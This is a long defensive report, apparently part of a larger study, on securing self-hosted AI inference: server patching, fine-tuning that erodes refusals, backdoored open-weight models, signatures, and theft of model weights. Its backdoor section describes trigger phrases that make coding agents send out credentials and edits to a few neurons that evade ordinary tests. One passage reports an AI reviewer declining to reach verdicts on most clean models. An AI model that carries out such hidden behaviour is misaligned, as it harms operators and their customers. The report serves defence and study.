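The dispute made the flaw awkward to manage. As Lumelsky and Elbaz point out, a scanner could detect the CVE, but there was no particular version to upgrade to. Operators needed to close off the network instead of waiting years for a patch. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), a record in Google's open-source vulnerability database, still marks the flaw as disputed but includes a note that users of version 2.52.0 and later can turn on token authentication.

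Anyscale was right that a program built to run other people's code needs protection around it. Its concern that authentication would give operators false confidence is harder to defend after two campaigns against operators who had neither a login nor an isolated network. Optional authentication also leaves those operators to decide whether to turn it on.

Distributors can assess a flaw for themselves. Red Hat tracked Ray's job-submission flaw as a high-severity vulnerability in *Bug 2387122 (CVE-2023-48022)* (2025). Six months later, it listed the flaw among those it had fixed in a new vLLM image.

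### How quickly operators update

Few studies measure how quickly inference servers are patched. The closest figure comes from the 12,269 open Ollama servers that LeakIX found in February 2026. Roughly 1,000 of them (8%) were running versions with a flaw from 2024 that gives an attacker full control of the program's container, and often of the machine itself.

Some of the other 92% may never have updated, since an operator that installed Ollama in 2025 would have started with a fixed version. LeakIX sampled only servers open to the internet without a password, and their operators may be less careful than most. To measure patching speed, a researcher would have to identify the servers running a vulnerable version on the day a fix was released and check them repeatedly until their version changed.

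*Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) reports a much larger number, 133,411, but it counts pairs of one publicly reachable service and one known flaw that affects its version. A single server with ten flaws therefore adds ten to the total. About 35.5% of the pairs involved flaws that could expose model files.

Matching flaws to version numbers can also mislead. CVE-2026-22778 does not affect a server that runs a vulnerable version of vLLM but does not use video. A distributor may also repair a flaw without changing the version number that a scanner checks.

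Operators can measure how quickly they patch by recording when each fix became available and when they installed it, and the GDPR already gives many of them a reason to keep such records.

### What a paid distributor promises

An operator that wants more help can buy a supported version of vLLM, such as Red Hat AI Inference. Under its life cycle policy, Red Hat releases fixes "as they become available" for flaws that it rates moderate or worse and that score at least 7.0 out of 10. The policy sets no deadline in days. Customers must normally move to the latest supported version to receive fixes, and Red Hat decides case by case whether to fix an older one.

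Customers still have to install fixes themselves. Red Hat releases fixes as new images and announces them in security advisories, according to its *Chapter 5. Lifecycle and update policy*. Customers must register their machines to receive email notices, according to *Chapter 5. Asynchronous errata updates*. For a related product, Red Hat Enterprise Linux AI, Red Hat does not support direct use of the product's components or any software that customers add.

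The advisories and the data that Red Hat supplies to NVD show how long customers waited for three of the vLLM fixes in 2026.

| Flaw | Public record | Red Hat version 3.2 | Red Hat version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22778 | 2 February | 27 February (25 days) | Late June (about 21 weeks) |
| CVE-2026-27893 | 26 March | 20 May (55 days) | About 8 April (13 days) |
| Flaw in Python's optimized mode | 22 June | By 7 July (15 days) | Not listed |

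The dates for version 3.3 are approximate because they come from timestamps in the build numbers and from Red Hat's updates to the records. The long delay for CVE-2026-22778 may also overstate the danger, because a record can list an image as affected when a customer has no way to trigger the flaw. Even so, customers of the two versions waited very different times for the same fix, and neither version consistently got fixes first. For CVE-2026-27893, Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:19724* (2026) was one of the releases that brought the fix to version 3.2, about six weeks after version 3.3 had it.

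An operator that used vLLM directly could have installed version 0.14.1 on the day the video flaw became public. If it updated only once a month, it would have waited about 15 days on average. A Red Hat customer on version 3.2 with the same monthly schedule would have waited about 40 days, including 25 for Red Hat's new image and 15 for its own next update.

This comparison leaves out most of what the customer is paying for. Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:3462* (2026), the release of 27 February, also repaired flaws in encryption software, a database, image-processing libraries and the text editor Vim, all included in the image. One of the vLLM fixes repaired a flaw that let an attacker try to guess a valid access key from small differences in response time. An operator that builds its own image has to track all these components or rely on a scanner, and must also notice when a vLLM update leaves an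 old component in place.

A paid distributor takes over much of the tracking, repackaging and testing and gives the operator someone to complain to, but it can delay patches by weeks. This is probably still worthwhile for a company without the staff to follow a few dozen software projects, as long as the company restricts access to the server until the patch arrives.

### Why CVE counts cannot rank products

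CVEFeed, a website that collects vulnerability records, listed 37 CVEs for vLLM by April 2026, 8 of them critical and 15 high. This count doesn't measure how unsafe vLLM is compared with other inference servers, because popular software attracts more researchers, who find more flaws. A project that publishes an advisory for every flaw also accumulates more CVEs than one that fixes flaws without announcing them. The Ollama memory leak might not have received a CVE if Cyera had given up after its first application to MITRE.

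Vulnerability counts can also be too high. CVE-2026-27893 and CVE-2026-4944, for example, appear to describe the same defect. Counts give a flaw that affects only an unusual running mode the same weight as one that affects every server.

Comparing self-hosted software with managed services is harder still. A provider can fix a flaw in its own service without asking customers to install anything, and it often publishes no CVE number. The same flaw in software that customers run themselves usually needs a public record so that they know to act. A managed service may run the same open-source inference server that its customers would have used, but outsiders would have no record of whether it had the same flaw for a day or for three months.

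Hosting providers have a practical advantage in patching. Anyscale, for example, could fix every hosted customer's copy of Ray itself, while each self-hosting operator had to learn of the fix and install it.

### Why weights cannot be patched like software

A software patch changes particular lines of code, and everyone who installs it gets the same repair. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights acting together, and developers can rarely identify which ones cause a weakness, so they usually train the model further and release new weights. An operator that runs the original model unmodified can download the new weights, test them and switch over, much as it would with a software update.

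Fine-tuning breaks this routine. Let *W₀* be the weights that the developer first released and *D* the change that the operator made by fine-tuning. The operator runs

*W₀ + D*.

The developer then repairs a weakness and releases *W₁*. The operator's copy does not change, and replacing it with *W₁* would discard *D*, which contains what the model learned from the operator's data. If the two releases have the same internal structure, the operator can try *W₁ + D*. But training produced *D* to suit *W₀*, so the combination may perform the operator's task badly or lose the repair. If the structure has changed, *D* cannot be added to *W₁*.

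Fine-tuning again from *W₁* and repeating all the tests is more dependable. The insurer needs to have kept its training set of claims letters or be able to rebuild it, but it may have had to delete some letters because customers were entitled to have their data erased. It also needs a record of which release it started from and staff who know how the earlier training was done.

Copies that need repair are also hard to find. A scanner can recognize an unmodified model by its hash, but fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash. Unless somebody recorded the model's origin, its file name may be the only clue. Many operators also download a version that a third party has fine-tuned. They then depend on the third party to repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired model, but that party may have lost interest in the project.

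Providers of managed services have the same technical problem with models their customers have fine-tuned. They can at least replace the unmodified model for everyone at once, and they probably know which release each customer's version came from.

Filters are easier to update than the model because they are separate from its weights. If a developer discovers that certain requests make its model reveal private data, an operator can block those requests the same day and fine-tune again later. But the filter has to recognize every variation of the request, so it is a weaker repair than training the model to refuse. When the operator fine-tunes again, the new training can weaken the refusal that the developer has just restored.

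## What experiments show about fine-tuning and tampered models

Fine-tuning drift can occur even when the training data is harmless. Qi and colleagues reported this in 2023, using standard instruction datasets, which are collections of requests with good answers. Researchers have since found the same effect with school mathematics, telecom standards and other everyday material. Other researchers have hidden malicious behaviour in open-weight models to see whether an operator would notice.

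### Why harmless data weakens refusals

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in its training, after it has learned to write. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects several explanations for why further training undoes that teaching so easily.

One reason fine-tuning can weaken refusals may be that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A model writes one token at a time, and each depends on those before it, so a reply that opens with "I can't" usually becomes a refusal, and one that opens with "Here is" usually becomes an answer. The insurer's training set pairs every claims letter with a helpful draft. Training on it makes the model more likely to open with an answer, and none of the examples train it to refuse.

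An invented calculation shows why the damage can go unnoticed. Suppose the original model refuses a certain harmful request 98% of the time and answers a certain harmless one 99% of the time. Fine-tuning then moves both towards answering by 2 units of log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement:

- Harmful request: ln(0.98/0.02) ≈ 3.9 in favour of refusing, which falls to 1.9. The model now refuses 87% of the time.
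- Harmless request: ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6 in favour of answering, which rises to 6.6. The model now answers 99.9% of the time.

The model complies with the harmful request about one time in eight instead of one in fifty, while scoring slightly better on a test of its ordinary work.

Refusals also seem to depend on a small share of the model's weights, and training for an unrelated purpose can disturb those weights. Further training of any kind tends to move a model back towards its behaviour before safety training, because it learned from far more text before that stage than during it. Researchers call this tendency elasticity.

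The choice of examples also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites work by He and colleagues, who found that harmless examples do more damage if the model represents them internally much as it represents harmful ones. Someone at the insurer could therefore read through the claims letters, confirm that they were harmless, and still not know how training on them would affect the model.

### How much the models lost

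*Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) measures attack success, the share of attempts that get a model to comply with a harmful request. Training on a harmless general dataset raised the average from 18.8% to 20.4%. Models trained on legal, engineering and cybersecurity material also became easier to attack, and the effect varied considerably between types of request. Scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same.

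*SafeCOMM* (2025) examines the loss of safety in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B after training on ordinary business data from the telecom industry, consisting of questions about standards and engineering practice. The three datasets ranged from 80 examples to about 600,000, and many of the examples were lists, tables or formulas. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), even training on school mathematics problems substantially reduced the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though by less than training on openly harmful data did.

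A company's own records also contain mistakes. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) compares OpenAI's gpt-4o with versions fine-tuned on finance, legal, health and programming data that contained varying shares of wrong answers. The original model gave no dangerous answers in finance, health or law, and was 96% to 100% accurate across the subjects. The fine-tuned versions came close to its safety and accuracy only when at least 90% of their training data was correct, and even then they often gave fewer excellent answers.

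Fine-tuning can harm a model's other qualities more than its safety. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compares published fine-tuned models with their originals on safety, cybersecurity, excessive refusal and general ability. General ability fell by an average of 9.5 points in the Llama models and 9.2 in the Qwen models. The Qwen models also scored 20.1 points worse on excessive refusal, meaning they turned down more harmless requests, while the Llama models improved slightly. Most of the fine-tuned models were worse overall, but the paper does not find "a uniform safety collapse".

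These experiments show that drift is common enough to test for, but not how many organizations it has harmed. A model that stops refusing a request causes an incident only if somebody makes that request, no filter or access limit stops the reply, and the reply does damage. The standard tests also consist mostly of requests for dangerous or criminal help. For the insurer, a model that discloses a customer's bank details is a bigger risk, and an average score on those tests is a poor measure of it.

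### When a provider hosts the fine-tuning

Self-hosting does not cause drift. OpenAI has not released gpt-4o's weights, so the training on finance and legal data must have run on a provider's servers. An organization that moves its fine-tuning to a managed service can therefore end up with the same weakened model, though the move changes who can check it.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists four defences against harmful fine-tuning: safety regression tests (rerunning earlier tests to check whether anything has broken), scans of adapters (small files of changed weights), signed updates, and limits on what customers can do through a fine-tuning interface. A provider can build these once for all its customers, but a self-hosting operator has to build its own and restrict who on its staff may start a training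 run.

| Check | Provider hosts the fine-tuning | Operator fine-tunes on its own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the data for harmful examples | Provider, which can refuse the job | Operator |
| Check the data for errors and personal records | Customer | Operator |
| Retest general refusals | Provider, and the customer should ask for the results | Operator |
| Retest the organization's own rules | Customer | Operator |
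| Inspect the new weights | Provider | Operator |
| Keep the earlier version | Provider, if the contract requires it | Operator |

Screening the data is the weakest of these checks, because only a test of the finished model can show what the training did. A filter for harmful examples won't flag harmless ones, which can still cause drift. It can also miss a deliberate attack. *Safety Offset Learning* cites research by Halawi and colleagues in which the attackers encoded harmful requests and replies so that every training example looked harmless.

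A provider's test is also incomplete because the provider doesn't know the customer's rules. It can check that a model still refuses to help with a burglary, but it can't know that the insurer's assistant must never quote an account number in a draft. The insurer has to test that rule wherever the model runs.

So far, whoever fine-tunes a model has to apply the more promising remedies for drift. *RefusalGuard* describes a training method that preserves refusals much better than the usual one while still teaching the model mathematics. *Safety Direction Adapter* describes a patch for an already fine-tuned model. A developer can publish such tools and report how easily its model drifts, but the operator has to use the tools. For now, then, the operator can prevent drift more easily than the developer can by building a model that keeps its refusals, whether or not the operator's changes are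 large enough to make it a provider in law.

### A routine for testing changes

The insurer needs a baseline before it trains anything. Its staff would write a fixed set of test prompts and run them on the unmodified model. The set should cover four things:

- harmful requests that the model should refuse;
- malicious instructions hidden in documents, such as a claims letter telling the model to reveal another customer's file;
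- harmless requests that the model should answer;
- the ordinary work of drafting replies.

The staff should test the model alone to see whether it has drifted, and inside the finished application to see whether the filters make up for any drift.

They should then repeat the whole set of tests after every change, including a new round of fine-tuning, a new release from the developer, or new standing instructions. Compressing the model to save memory and merging it with another model also count as changes, and Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that both can weaken protections. Changes that look purely technical, such as compression, are the easiest to let through without a test.

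The insurer should set the threshold for rejection before anyone sees the results, because a team that has spent a month on a model will be tempted to excuse a poor score. Some failures should be disqualifying on their own, such as disclosing a bank account number. For the rest, the threshold can be a rise in the failure rate, but the test has to be large enough to detect it. Suppose the original model fails on 2% of harmful requests and the insurer wants to notice a rise to 5%. The usual formula for the number of prompts is

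*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²,

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two failure rates. The constants allow a 5% risk of a false alarm and give an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. Here *n* is about 585. With only 50 prompts, the original would fail about one and the weakened model two or three, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. Using the same prompts for both versions usually reduces the number needed.

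Even if a model passes all of *n* tests, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. The insurer would need 300 prompts without a failure to say that the rate is probably below 1%.

If the new version fails, the old one should stay in service. The insurer has to keep the earlier weights, their settings and the test results, and its staff should practise switching back. They can then look for the training examples that caused the failure, change the training method or apply a patch, and test again. They may also decide that they don't need fine-tuning. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* concludes that in many fields a model may be safer without fine-tuning, or when fine-tuned only on carefully checked data.

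### Models altered before the operator receives them

A routine like this compares the operator's version with the model the operator downloaded, so if somebody had already tampered with the download, the baseline would be wrong.

The main worry is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a phrase or a date. Microsoft notes that models with backdoors are also called sleeper agents, and that Anthropic found several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Some downloaded models run program code while loading, but a backdoored model can consist only of weights. The harm comes from what it writes, which matters most when the model is an agent whose output becomes commands on a computer.

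In October 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery built a tampered version of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *How abliterated models can get you pwned* describes how the model worked as a coding assistant inside Codex, OpenAI's command-line tool, but sent the project's passwords and keys to a server the researchers controlled when a message contained a trigger phrase. It did this in all 50 tests with the phrase and behaved correctly in all 50 without it. The training took about two and a half hours and cost about $8.

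The model held only a web address, so whoever controlled that address could change the attack months after an operator had installed the model. ProjectDiscovery's title refers to models altered to remove their refusals, which the company calls the most popular reason for downloading altered weights, but any fine-tuned or merged version could carry the same backdoor. The company sells security testing, so it has a commercial interest in its finding that almost nothing in use today would notice the attack. The 50 clean results are weaker evidence than they look, because they are compatible with a true error rate of 6%.

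A developer's reputation offers no protection if somebody else has altered the copy. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, AISLE, another security company, reports that it planted the same backdoor in five well-known open-weight models with one small round of fine-tuning each, and got the same result in every model it validated. AISLE also trained models to react to a general idea instead of a fixed phrase, so there is no suspicious phrase to search for.

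Attackers can also plant a backdoor through the training data. In a smaller model, ProjectDiscovery needed only 15 altered examples among 1,500 to make the hidden behaviour appear in 75% to 98% of triggered tests. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn of poisoned datasets as well as poisoned models. An operator that fine-tunes a genuine model on a dataset from a public website can unknowingly build the backdoor itself.

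#### Changing a tiny part of the model

Two other experiments changed very little of the model. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used a component new to large open-weight models, a built-in memory from which the model looks up learned values. They changed 0.019% of the parameters of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, all in the part that feeds this memory into the rest of the model.

In *Lazarus, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft edited fewer than ten neurons, the units that each add a little to a model's choice of the next token. They picked neurons that normally do almost nothing, so the model's other behaviour hardly changed. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, they altered seven of more than 12,000 neurons. An AI agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.5, had discovered the basic technique in February 2026.

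| Experiment | Model | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProjectDiscovery | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Correct action in 50 of 50 tests | Stole credentials in 50 of 50 |
| Fogel and colleagues, HarmBench requests | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Complied with 0.9% of harmful requests | 47.8% |
| Fogel and colleagues, AdvBench requests | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 0.0% | 64.0% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Nemotron-Terminal-8B | Planted command never appeared | At least 98.8% |
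| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | Planted command never appeared | 83.7% |

Ordinary tests would probably not have revealed either change. On 100 factual questions, one of the altered Qwen3.8 models got 84 right and the original got 87. The edited Qwen3.6-27B completed 37 of 88 computer tasks, and the original completed 41. With so few tasks, chance makes each score uncertain by about five percentage points, which is more than the difference between the two scores.

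Zeng and colleagues measured whether the model would predict the planted command in recorded sessions, not whether an agent working freely would carry out a complete attack. In their main tests, the command only printed a harmless line of text. Fogel and colleagues say they aimed to show that such an attack can exist, not how common it is. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that nobody has yet seen the edited-neuron technique in real use.

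### Searching the weights for a backdoor

An operator that holds a model's weights can inspect them, which a customer of a managed service cannot do. AI News reported that a scanner Microsoft presented in February 2026 detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner needs the weights, so it doesn't work on a model behind an API. It can't repair a backdoored model, so the operator's main option is to discard it.

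Zeng and colleagues first asked two AI models to examine 114 edited and 103 unedited models, one at a time and without the original for comparison. GPT-6 Astra identified 83 of the edited models but declined to reach a verdict on 102 of the unedited ones, which would leave an operator with many undecided cases. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly cleared 96 of the unedited models but also cleared 47 that had backdoors, so an operator relying on it could deploy a tampered model.

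The team then built a detector, based partly on clues from the AI models, that looks for unusual patterns in the last layer's weights. On models it had not seen, it caught 32 of 35 edited ones (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 others (9.7%). All the edited models were made with the same technique from the same three original models, so the detector may do worse against a different kind of backdoor.

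Its false alarms also matter more than they first appear to. Suppose one published model in a thousand has such a backdoor. Among 100,000 models:

- Backdoored: 100, of which the detector flags about 91.
- Clean: 99,900, of which it flags about 9,700.

Fewer than 1% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. This assumes an invented rate of one backdoored model in a thousand, but the problem remains for any rare attack. An alarm is a reason to look more closely, and the best next step is usually to compare the model's weights with the original's. Zeng and colleagues point out that legitimate fine-tuning and compression change many weights a little, whereas their backdoor changes a few groups of weights a lot.

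They recommend that model hubs, the websites where people download weights, scan every model they host and show its origin and scan results before the download. Like secure defaults in inference servers, this could save thousands of operators from each having to do the same work.

### What a signature proves

Checking a cryptographic signature avoids false alarms because it only compares the hash of the downloaded files with the one the publisher signed, without evaluating the model. It would therefore catch an edit to seven neurons that no benchmark could detect.

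Fogel and colleagues tested this on the full Qwen3.8 model. Their checker accepted the original files and rejected the altered ones before loading. The check has to cover every file. A check of only the large table in the model's memory would have passed the altered version, because the attack left that table unchanged.

A signature vouches only for the files as they were when somebody signed them, so its value depends on when the tampering took place.

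| When somebody alters the model | Result of the signature check | What else might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| After the developer signs it and before the operator downloads it | Fails | Comparison with the original |
| On the operator's disk, after the first check | Fails only if the operator checks again | Access logs |
| Before the developer signs it | Passes | The developer's own scans and access controls |
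| In a modified version that a third party signs and publishes | Passes | Comparison with the original, a scan of the weights |

ProjectDiscovery describes the last case. Somebody who publishes a backdoored coding model under their own name can also sign it, and the signature will correctly show that nobody else has changed it. Developers of proprietary models worry about tampering before signing too, because an employee who can write to the weights could plant a backdoor. An operator that licenses such a model depends on the developer to prevent this, as does every customer of the developer's managed service.

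According to Zeng and colleagues, a signed record can also list a model's earlier versions and each round of fine-tuning, and standards groups such as C2PA now have formats for this. The insurer could sign the new weights together with the hash of the model it started from, the hash of its training set and its test results. If it later had to go back to an earlier version, it could confirm that the copy on its disk was the one that had passed the tests.

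No signature or scan covers every case, so the operator also needs to limit what a backdoored model could do. Zeng and colleagues observe that how much an attack can do depends on the agent's permissions, not on how many neurons the attacker edits. If the insurer's model can only hand a draft to an employee, a triggered command only adds a strange line of text to a letter. If the model can run programs, use the network and read stored passwords, the same command gives the attacker roughly the access of a logged-in employee. Zeng and colleagues advise operators to keep passwords and important systems out of an agent's reach, record its commands and network connections, and require a person's approval before consequential actions. An organization that uses a managed model has to do the same, because it still decides what its application lets the model do.

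## What incident reports show about stolen and leaked weights

Stealing a model's weights, unlike tampering with them, leaves the original unchanged, so the owner may never notice. Who suffers the loss depends on who owns the weights.

If someone copies an unmodified open-weight model, nobody loses anything, and RAND (2024) sees no value in keeping particular copies of it secret.

Fine-tuned weights are different because their theft would harm both the insurer and its customers. A thief who copied the model could learn how the insurer handles claims and obtain any customer details in the weights. The thief could also query the copy indefinitely, with no logs, filters or request limits.

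When licensed weights are stolen or leaked, the main victim is the developer, which has placed its property on a machine someone else controls. The best-documented leak involved licensed weights.

### The Mistral leak

On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. A link on the message board 4chan drew attention to it the same day. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, the model's page specified the same prompt format, or layout for requests, as the French company Mistral's models. The model also came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. People guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantizing a model means storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware.

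Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the guess and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The model was an old one that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. The leaked version was quantized and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a copy's source. In his statement, Mensch did not say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the customer.

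According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, Mensch joked on the model's page that the poster "might consider attribution". Mistral did not ask for the model's removal, which would have achieved little by then. In the discussion under Mensch's comment, *Might consider attribution*, one user pointed out that people had already converted the model back to a higher-precision format several times. The conversion does not restore the lost precision, but it makes further training easier.

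Mistral could joke about the leak because it had already moved on to better models. A company whose newest model leaked this way would lose much more and would be just as powerless to get the weights back. The watermark may have helped identify the source, but only the customer could have stopped its employee from copying the file.

### Few later cases

Very little has been made public since then. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no detailed public report of an outsider stealing fine-tuned weights from an operator's own server. The closest case happened at a managed service.

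On 6 October 2026, Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Its first notice reported no sign of access to customers' models or datasets, according to the Taiwanese news article *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). On 9 November, Fireworks corrected this, saying the breach had affected "secrets [passwords and access keys], datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

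"Incomplete models" could mean partly copied files or models still in training. A partly copied file may be useless to a thief, but a half-trained model can run and may already contain private data.

Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that in a second break-in, on 24 October, the attackers reached Fireworks' development machines through the cloud company that hosted them. A customer that stores its weights with a managed service may therefore also depend on a cloud company that it has no contract with.

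Two other reports are related, but neither describes an actual theft of weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intruder who accessed internal datasets and credentials in July. In a demonstration, Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, showed that a malicious model on Google's managed platform Vertex AI could copy a customer's other fine-tuned models.

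The shortage of reports is a poor guide to how often thefts happen. Fireworks needed more than a month and hired investigators to establish that its intruders had reached models. An operator that keeps no logs might never discover a theft. A company that discovers one usually has no duty to tell the public unless the weights contain personal data. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

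### Copying weights from an open server

The evidence that thieves could copy fine-tuned weights is stronger than the evidence that they have done so. For example, Ollama has a function that uploads a model from a server to another location. If the server has no password, a stranger may be able to use this function to send themselves the owner's model.

When Hou and colleagues tested their sample of Ollama servers, the function that lists installed models responded on 75% of them, and the upload function responded on 54%. They made only harmless, read-only requests and took no models, so a response doesn't prove that they could have copied a complete model.

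LeakIX reports that some of the open servers it found held proprietary fine-tuned models that took months of work. Some servers had more than 30 models. LeakIX warns that outsiders could copy the fine-tuned models, but it does not report that anyone has. Many open servers probably hold only public models, which are not worth stealing, and neither study counts the servers that hold private ones.

If the insurer's model has 8 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, a thief could copy the 16-gigabyte file in about two minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the insurer trained an adapter instead of changing the whole model, the thief needs only the adapter, because the original model is free to download. An adapter might be 100 megabytes and take less than a second to copy.

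A login or a closed port would block this route, but encrypting the disk would not, because a running server decrypts the file before passing it on.

### Sealing weights on a customer's machine

A developer that licenses a model has a harder problem, because it may need to protect the weights from the people who run the server. An administrator can normally read everything in a machine's memory, including weights the server has decrypted for use. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) therefore distinguishes the theft of stored files and keys from the theft of decrypted weights held by a compromised program.

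Confidential computing is meant to prevent the second kind. It relies on processors with a protected area of memory that the machine's other software and its administrators cannot read. Google uses it to offer Gemini, its proprietary model, in customers' own data centres through Google Distributed Cloud. A version for NVIDIA's Blackwell processors was in preview in April 2026. Buck writes in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* that it keeps prompts and fine-tuning data encrypted and hidden even from the infrastructure's operators. The same technology also protects the model from unauthorized access and tampering, according to The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses*.

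In general, a developer can protect licensed weights this way in six steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the customer the encrypted file, but keeps the key.
2. The customer's machine starts the inference server inside the protected area. The protection also has to cover the AI processor and the data travelling to and from it.
3. The hardware computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that the chip maker built in. This is attestation, by which the machine proves what software it is running.
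4. A verifier, which is a separate service that the developer trusts, checks the signature and compares the hash with those of approved versions.
5. If they match, the verifier allows the release of the key to the protected area, where the server decrypts the weights.
6. The permission expires after a set time, and the machine has to prove its state again. Microsoft calls this a renewable lease.

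If an administrator changes the inference server to save the decrypted weights to a disk, the hash of the software changes, the verifier does not release the key, and the administrator has only an encrypted file. If Mistral had supplied its model only in this form, the customer's employee would have had nothing useful to post. But the technology was hardly an option at the time. In mid-2024, RAND still described confidential computing for model weights as not ready for production.

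It matters who runs the verifier. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes how users of one Google cloud service can have Intel check the machine before it receives any keys, so they need not take Google's word for its state. When licensed weights run on a customer's premises, the worry is instead that a customer who controlled the verifier could approve its own altered software.

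When a developer seals the weights and keeps the key, it can also help prevent theft itself, so it relies less on a contract to make its customer careful.

An operator can protect its own fine-tuned weights in the same way. If the insurer rents machines from Microsoft, it can hold the key and hide the weights from Microsoft's administrators. On the insurer's own hardware, the method would mainly protect the weights from the insurer's own administrators, and only if a different team controlled the key.

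### What the customer still has to do

The customer still guards the building, manages its users' accounts and decides what the model may do. Its other duties depend on the product. Google Cloud says that Google Distributed Cloud manages the infrastructure, whereas an operator that assembled its own system would also have to manage that itself.

A protected area keeps the host from reading the weights, but it does not stop an attacker from giving the model malicious instructions through its normal interface. Microsoft recommends placing a separate program between the model and other systems. This program allows only listed actions and releases passwords only for approved ones. An approved server can still load a poisoned model, so the customer has to check where the weights came from.

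Patching becomes more complicated because a fix for the inference server changes the server's hash, and the verifier has to approve the new version before it can receive the key. If the developer is slow to approve it, the customer has to choose between running software with a known flaw and shutting the model down, so a licence should set a deadline for approvals. The developer can also speed up patching by removing a flawed version from the approved list, which forces a negligent customer to update.

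Sites without an internet connection are the hardest to secure. Microsoft warns that these sites cannot rely on live monitoring, policy updates or being able to withdraw permission. The developer has to choose how long the machine may run before it needs a new lease. A one-day lease could leave a hospital without its assistant during a long network failure, but a six-month lease would give someone who stole the machine up to six months to attack it while it still worked.

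### Attacks that defeat the protection

Attestation shows that a server is running an approved version of its software, but that version can still have flaws. An attacker who takes control of the inference server through a bug like those in vLLM is inside the protected area with the decrypted weights. The hash may not reveal this, because the attacker has not replaced the program that the hardware measured at startup.

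The customer also has the hardware. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes breaking a chip's physical protection and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals a machine leaks, such as electromagnetic emissions. These attacks take more skill than copying a file, but a dishonest customer that controls the locks and cameras could work on its own machine for months without interruption.

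Attackers can also copy a model without its weights by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation. The copy is usually imperfect, but keys and encryption don't prevent this kind of copying. RAND recommends limiting how many requests each user can make. A developer can enforce such a limit more easily on its own service than in a customer's data centre, where it may not see the requests.

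Finally, the thief may find another copy. Every customer that receives a licensed model adds a place from which it can leak. If each of *n* customers has an independent chance *p* of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

When 20 customers hold copies of the weights, one careless customer can leak them even if the other 19 take precautions. If each customer has an independent 1% chance of a leak, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%.

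### How much defence is enough

RAND's report, which drew on interviews with security and AI experts, sorts defences into five security levels according to the attackers they should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table gives a few examples.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access control, multi-factor authentication, regular updates |
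| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, keys in a management system, logs of all sensitive access |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
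| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

RAND wrote its report for companies that develop the most advanced models, but the report also covers models that a separate organization runs on its own premises. An Ollama server that anyone can use without a password doesn't even meet SL1. The Mistral leak involved an insider, so preventing it would have required SL3. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2 and calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Fireworks attributed its first breach to a criminal group, and defending against such a group probably requires SL3 too.

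Some SL3 measures, such as limiting access to the weights, are easier for an ordinary operator than for a large AI company. Some experts told RAND that the number of people with access had to fall to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. An AI company has many researchers who work with its models, but at the insurer perhaps three people need to handle the model file, and everyone else can use the application.

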